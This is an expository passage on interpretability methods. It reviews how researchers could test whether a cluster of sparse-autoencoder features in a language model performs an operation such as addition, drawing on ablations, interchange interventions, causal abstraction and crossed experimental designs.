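Researchers often try to locate a fact inside a model so that they can edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this works in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activity in one place at a time. If restoring a place recovers the answer, the model is supposed to store the fact there.

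The tracing results gave essentially no guidance about which MLP layer to edit in the standard task of replacing a fact with a new one. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Tracing was somewhat more useful when the task was to restore the correct answer despite a scrambled subject, which is close to what tracing measures. Even then, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success much better than the tracing results did.

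One possible reason, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. Another is that a layer may be the wrong unit. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that experiments on single layers suggest layers are too coarse to be a model's natural parts. Either way, removing M could harm arithmetic even if a different place is better for editing it, so anyone who wants to edit the model has to test the edit itself. A successful edit in M also would not show that the model does its arithmetic there.

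### The same feature in different prompts

Even an accurate measurement of what a feature does in one prompt may poorly predict what it does in another. Hoang and colleagues examined this using three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where Li and colleagues found the lobes.

Three of their tasks require the model to follow a pattern or rule in the prompt. In one, the model has to continue a list of random words that begins to repeat itself. In another, it has to learn which label goes with certain words, and in the third it applies rules about invented things, such as "every storpist is a stopin". A fourth task, translation, combines a pattern in the prompt with knowledge of vocabulary. For each task, they kept the features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, and also checked that this held across different prompts. For comparison,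 they selected features that could be swapped to change which country the model assigns to a city.

They first confirmed that the features for the four prompt-based tasks matter. They ablated each task's features together and compared the damage with that from ablating 20 control groups, matched for size and for how often and how strongly their features were active. The targeted ablation did more damage than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In the best example, removing 20 features cut accuracy on the invented rules from 100% to 18%, while the controls left it at 92% on average. The smallest effect was a drop to 96%, compared with 98% for the controls.

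Hoang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts. Each removal changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, and these changes can be treated as a vector. If a feature always promotes the same words, its vectors all point the same way. They measured this alignment by the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, and also looked for looser patterns, such as vectors that vary within only a few dimensions. The table adds up their results for the three SAEs, leaving out city features with too few usable contexts.

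| Pattern of effects | Prompt-based tasks (239 features) | Countries of cities (10,632 features) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| No pattern assigned | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

Few features of either kind had a consistent direction, and even most of the features for cities had no clear pattern. The comparison between the columns is rough because the researchers selected the two groups in very different ways, and a feature that served several tasks appears more than once in the first group. The results also come from one layer of one small model.

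The scatter must come from how the later layers respond, because removing a given feature always subtracts the same direction at layer 12 and only the amount varies. Steering with a fixed direction may therefore work in some prompts and fail in others, even if the feature's label is accurate.

We would expect features that help with copying to have scattered effects. Removing such a feature might lower the score of "apple" when the model should copy "apple", and of "car" when it should copy "car". The arrows representing these two changes would be at right angles, with a similarity of zero, even though the feature did the same job both times. Hoang and colleagues give this explanation, but their measure cannot confirm it because it does not account for which answer is correct in each prompt. Measuring the change in the correct answer's score would be a better check.

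The same applies to a cluster that performs an operation. If M adds, removing it should lower the score of 12 after "7 + 5 =" and the score of 9 after "6 + 3 =". Its role would have to be described by a rule that connects the inputs to the output, because no list of the words it promotes would capture it. A cluster that merely promoted number words would have more consistent effects and be easier to steer with, but it would be wrong to say that it adds. If M contained some features that copy digits, some that add them and some that recognize textbook prose, it would have no single role, even if removing it harmed only mathematics.

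## What experiments would justify the claim?

To show that a cluster has a single role, an experimenter has to propose the role in advance and look for results that other roles would not produce. Several published standards include this requirement, but they differ in where the experimenter should start and how much evidence is required.

### Published standards

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring a mechanism, all resting on another about measurement. Applied to a math lobe, they raise these questions:

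| Principle | Question about the lobe |
|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how researchers measure | Does the lobe reappear with a different window, threshold or corpus? |
| 1. The choice of unit is a hypothesis | Would a few neurons, or a subspace, explain the behaviour better? |
| 2. Information can be present but unused | Does the answer change when the numbers in the lobe change? |
| 3. Causal relevance differs from causal role | Does the lobe hold the digits, the result or the choice of operation? |
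| 4. The roles of parts differ from their organization | What feeds the lobe, and what depends on it? |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Do other tasks, seeds and models give the same result? |

Hu and colleagues illustrate organization with an experiment on mice that had to plan a movement and wait before making it. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both sides, it did not return before the wait ended. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

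Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state exactly what quantity they are trying to learn, then check whether their evidence rules out other values of it. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from correlations, through the average effects of interventions, to what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung can't establish a claim on a higher one.

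Even the right kind of evidence may fit several hypotheses until an experiment tests a case where their predictions differ. A feature that distinguishes honest from dishonest text might equally well deserve the label "formal" if all the honest examples were formal. A math lobe has the same problem if nearly all the mathematics in the corpus is written in a stiff, technical style.

Joshi and colleagues also had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were not counted. The figures are rough, since the seven language models used to check the ratings agreed only moderately. They also describe how the claims were worded, not whether the findings were correct.

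*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) calls for explaining a network at four levels. For addition, these might be the problem (turning two numbers into their sum), an algorithm (adding digits and carrying), the basic operations it uses (looking up the sum of two digits) and the parts of the network that carry out those operations. The paper also calls for severe tests, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false, and suggests trying out the tests on systems whose design is already known.

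The standards have different implications for a newly found lobe. A lobe is a set of parts without a proposed algorithm, so Vilas and colleagues would consider finding one at most half of the work, and would also want a theory of the task to guide the search. Hu and colleagues let researchers start with any unit they are prepared to abandon. Joshi and colleagues care less about where a hypothesis came from, but are the strictest about calling something "the mechanism". Learning what would have happened in one case is easier in a language model than in medicine, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without a change. It is much harder to rule out every other mechanism that fits the results.

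### One small sum

Causal abstraction turns a proposed algorithm into predictions about individual answers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y and stores the result at some location L.

To test whether L holds x + y, researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 6, which gives 15. They then repeat the first run but replace the activity at L with its activity from the second, a swap called an interchange intervention. If L holds x + y, the network should now add 4 + 5 to the original 3 and answer 12. The hypothesis passes completely if the prediction is right for every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to approximate matches, which researchers usually score by interchange intervention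 accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

An experimenter who can test only a few pairs must choose them carefully. Here, every number in the second run is 3 higher than in the first, so a location holding y + z would also give 12. A second run on 5, 8 and 4 would separate the possibilities:

| What L holds | Answer after swapping from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after swapping from 5, 8, 4 |
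|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 17 |

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted every input. The best was x + y, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

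In a swap test, the hypothesis that a layer holds the total scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the model had not yet added anything. The swapped subspace was large enough to carry everything the answer depended on, so the later layers computed the answer to the problem the swapped values came from. A lobe with half the features in a layer could pass a swap test for the same reason.

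Researchers can also make a swap succeed by searching for the best subspace to swap. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) benchmarked such methods in *MIB* and found that a supervised search for directions worked best and that SAE features were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from searches that allow non-linear translations between activity and concepts. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a translation of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

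*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding such a variable in a non-linear form, which is some reason to keep to linear searches. Swapping a whole lobe avoids the problem because it involves no search. Anyone who searches for the best subspace inside a lobe should test that subspace on new problems and run the same search inside random groups of features.

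### The operation and its rivals

A test of a math lobe should begin with a list of the operations the lobe might perform. "Mathematics" is too vague to predict anything, and even addition involves several steps. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) locates three of them in Llama-3 8B: the model works out which calculation a word problem needs at around layers 13 and 14, moves the numbers into place at 15 and 16, and calculates at 18. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more detailed account of the calculation itself, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add a and b by combining their helices.

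The features in each lobe that Li and colleagues found all describe the same vector at layer 12, so none of them can take another's output as its input. Such a lobe can represent the numbers in a sum, the choice of operation or the result, but attention heads and MLPs have to do the adding. To support the claim that M performs an operation, an experimenter would also have to identify the attention heads and MLPs that carry it out.

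The experimenter should also decide which features belong to the lobe, which tasks to use and how to measure success before running the test. Guo and colleagues set a good example by choosing their features on 7,063 prompts and measuring effects on a separate 1,755. The test should use prompts the model can answer. Mueller and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B correctly answered only 65% of one- and two-digit additions and 43% of subtractions, so many ordinary arithmetic problems would be useless for testing a lobe in that model.

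### Crossing subject matter with operation

Most mathematical text combines a mathematical subject with something to calculate. A crossed design separates them by using all four combinations:

| | A sum to compute | Nothing to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical subject | "17 + 26 =" | "The author of the *Elements* was" |
| Everyday chat | "i had 17 stickers and mia gave me 26 more so now i have" | "mia gave me her best sticker, the one with the" |

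If the lobe tracks subject matter, it should be more active in the top row, and removing it should do more harm there. If the model needs it for addition, removing it should do more harm in the left-hand column. Row and column averages can hide an effect confined to one cell. Suppose removing the lobe lowers scores by 40 points on written sums, 3 on the history of mathematics, 4 on sums in chat and 2 on plain chat. Only the first drop is large, so the lobe is probably needed for sums in mathematical notation. The averages would suggest instead that subject and operation both matter, because the rows differ by an average of 18.5 points and the columns by 19.5.

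Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that would do well in the left-hand column. It is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, even when the text shows no sum, such as in a table of astronomical measurements where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the citation's year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

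### Removing the lobe, and removing everything else

The next step is to ablate the lobe, or samples of it if it is very large, and compare the damage with that from about a hundred matched controls. Replacing the features' activations with values from other real problems is safer than setting them to zero.

The opposite experiment keeps the lobe and replaces the rest of the layer with its activity on another problem. If the model still gets the original problem right, the lobe is sufficient at that layer. Mueller and colleagues use a score called faithfulness, adapted here to a lobe:

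f = [m(lobe) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Here m measures the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the other problem when the original activity is kept in the lobe alone, in none of the layer, or in the whole layer. If these preferences are 4, 1 and 5, f is 3/4, so the lobe recovers three-quarters of the lost preference. A lobe with half the features may score highly just because it is large. Running the same test on random halves of the dictionary would show how much of the score is due to size, and testing smaller parts of the lobe would show how much of the lobe the task needs.

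### Predicting a wrong answer

Swaps between different operations are especially useful for telling the rivals apart. For example, an experimenter could run the model on "7 + 5 =" and replace the lobe's activity with its activity on "8 × 3 =":

| What the lobe holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The two numbers | 11 |
| The choice of operation | 35 |
| The result | 24 |
| None of these | 12 |

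An answer of 24 is still ambiguous, because a lobe that held both the numbers and the choice of operation would also produce it. Trying to swap only one number can resolve this, because the swap should work before the model combines the numbers and fail afterwards.

Feucht and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month in a calendar question and get the answer that the new month implied. Just after the MLP, this swap worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the outcome worked almost every time. They traced the addition to 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2% of them. The model used these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

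They also copied activity from calendar questions into ordinary sums. Activity from "six months after August" should then make the model answer 14, not "February". In swaps from questions about months, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Vilas and colleagues recommend checking that a proposed mechanism also explains failures, and this one explains some of them. When the copied activity came from calendar questions the model had got wrong, 63% of swaps produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

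This is much better evidence of an operation than anything yet published about a lobe, and it also varies subject matter and operation independently. But it concerns one model, and the researchers started from a task rather than a cluster.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the tests with other dictionaries, seeds and models to check whether removing the lobe harms the same tasks and swapping its activity produces the same answers. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm changed little during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

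### Three invented lobes

The numbers in this example are invented. Lobes A, B and C come from three imaginary models, and each has the label "math lobe" because it is most active on mathematical text. The intact models score 90% on every task. The table shows how many percentage points each model loses when an experimenter removes its lobe, and the average loss when the experimenter instead removes one of that lobe's 99 matched controls.

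| Removed | Arithmetic | Code | Dialogue | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobe A | 41 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Controls for A | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Lobe B | 38 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Controls for B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Lobe C | 3 | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| Controls for C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With 500 questions per task, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but the large ones could not. Removing A harms arithmetic and little else. The model clearly depends on B, but not for mathematics in particular. Removing C harms arithmetic no more than removing its controls does, but it lowers the dialogue score by 24 points. Perhaps C's features track who is addressing whom, and are active in textbooks because the author keeps addressing the reader. The label "math lobe" would still describe where C is active, but it would be misleading about what the model uses C for.

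Suppose that a probe can read the last digit of a sum from any of the three lobes with at least 90% accuracy. Swaps produce the predicted answer to written sums in 80% of cases for A, 75% for B and 1% for C. For sums in everyday chat, the figures are 2%, 74% and 1%. The evidence for the five claims is then:

| Claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is active on mathematical text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
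| It carries information about mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model uses the information | In written sums | Yes | No sign of it |
| Removing it harms mathematics and little else | Yes, for written sums | No | No |
| It performs an operation | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Failing the test for one claim doesn't necessarily rule out another. B fails the test of selectivity but is a better place than A to look for general addition, because disrupting an operation that the model uses across many tasks would impair all of them. The swaps can't show whether B holds sums or just the numbers being added. To find out, the experimenter would have to swap single numbers, as Feucht and colleagues did, and trace which neurons combine them.

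### A dialogue lobe

"Dialogue" could refer to at least three operations. The lobe might help the model match a register, such as the casual wording of a chat. It might track turns, so that the model can predict who speaks next. Or it might help represent what a particular speaker knows and wants.

A slangy diary and a court transcript can help separate informal register from turn-taking, because the diary has no turns and the transcript is formal. If removing the lobe makes the model continue the diary in a stiffer style, register is the better explanation. If removing it makes the model choose the wrong speaker in both a chat and a transcript, turn-taking is the better explanation. Swapping the lobe's activity allows a more precise test. If the lobe handles turn-taking in a conversation between Ana and Ben, inserting its activity from a point where Ben is about to speak should make the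 model begin Ben's line even when it is Ana's turn.

To test whether the lobe represents speakers, an experimenter could write conversations between two people in which only one, Ana, knows that a parcel is next door, then ask the model where each person would say it is. If the lobe does represent speakers, removing it should make the model confuse what the two people know. If removing it causes the same confusion in a story without conversation, the lobe's role is broader than dialogue.

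In chat models, formatting is another possible explanation for a cluster's apparent function. Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active on almost any transcript formatted as an exchange between a human and an assistant. By default, they activate features for declining to answer, which are then suppressed by features for familiar names. Removing a "dialogue lobe" that contained such formatting features could make a model more willing to guess, even if the lobe played no part in following a conversation.

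### Cost, and when a weaker claim is enough

Most of these experiments need little compute on a small model. Testing three lobes with 99 controls each on four tasks of 500 questions takes 600,000 runs. At 50 tokens per question, a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do within a few hours. Attribution patching could narrow the search first. Training new dictionaries takes longer, about half a day each. Writing prompts that the model can answer and that distinguish between the rival explanations will probably take the longest.

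Some uses of a lobe don't justify that effort. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering needs only a group of directions that isolates the concept, while editing a single fact requires the right individual elements. Classifying text needs even less, because a classifier can use features that mix several concepts as long as the categories remain separable. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that success on well-chosen practical tasks is a better guide to progress than measures of a model's internals. Joshi and colleagues object that a method can succeed on a practical task for reasons that don't carry over, as when classifiers built on SAE features fail on a new kind of text.

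Someone who wants to sort a million documents can largely avoid that objection by checking a few hundred from the same collection by hand. If the lobe picks out the mathematical ones accurately enough, and does better than a list of keywords, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the lobe to add. They have to repeat the check if the collection changes, for example from journal articles to homework forums. An alarm for detecting when a model is calculating also has to pass the crossed-design test, including the sums about stickers.
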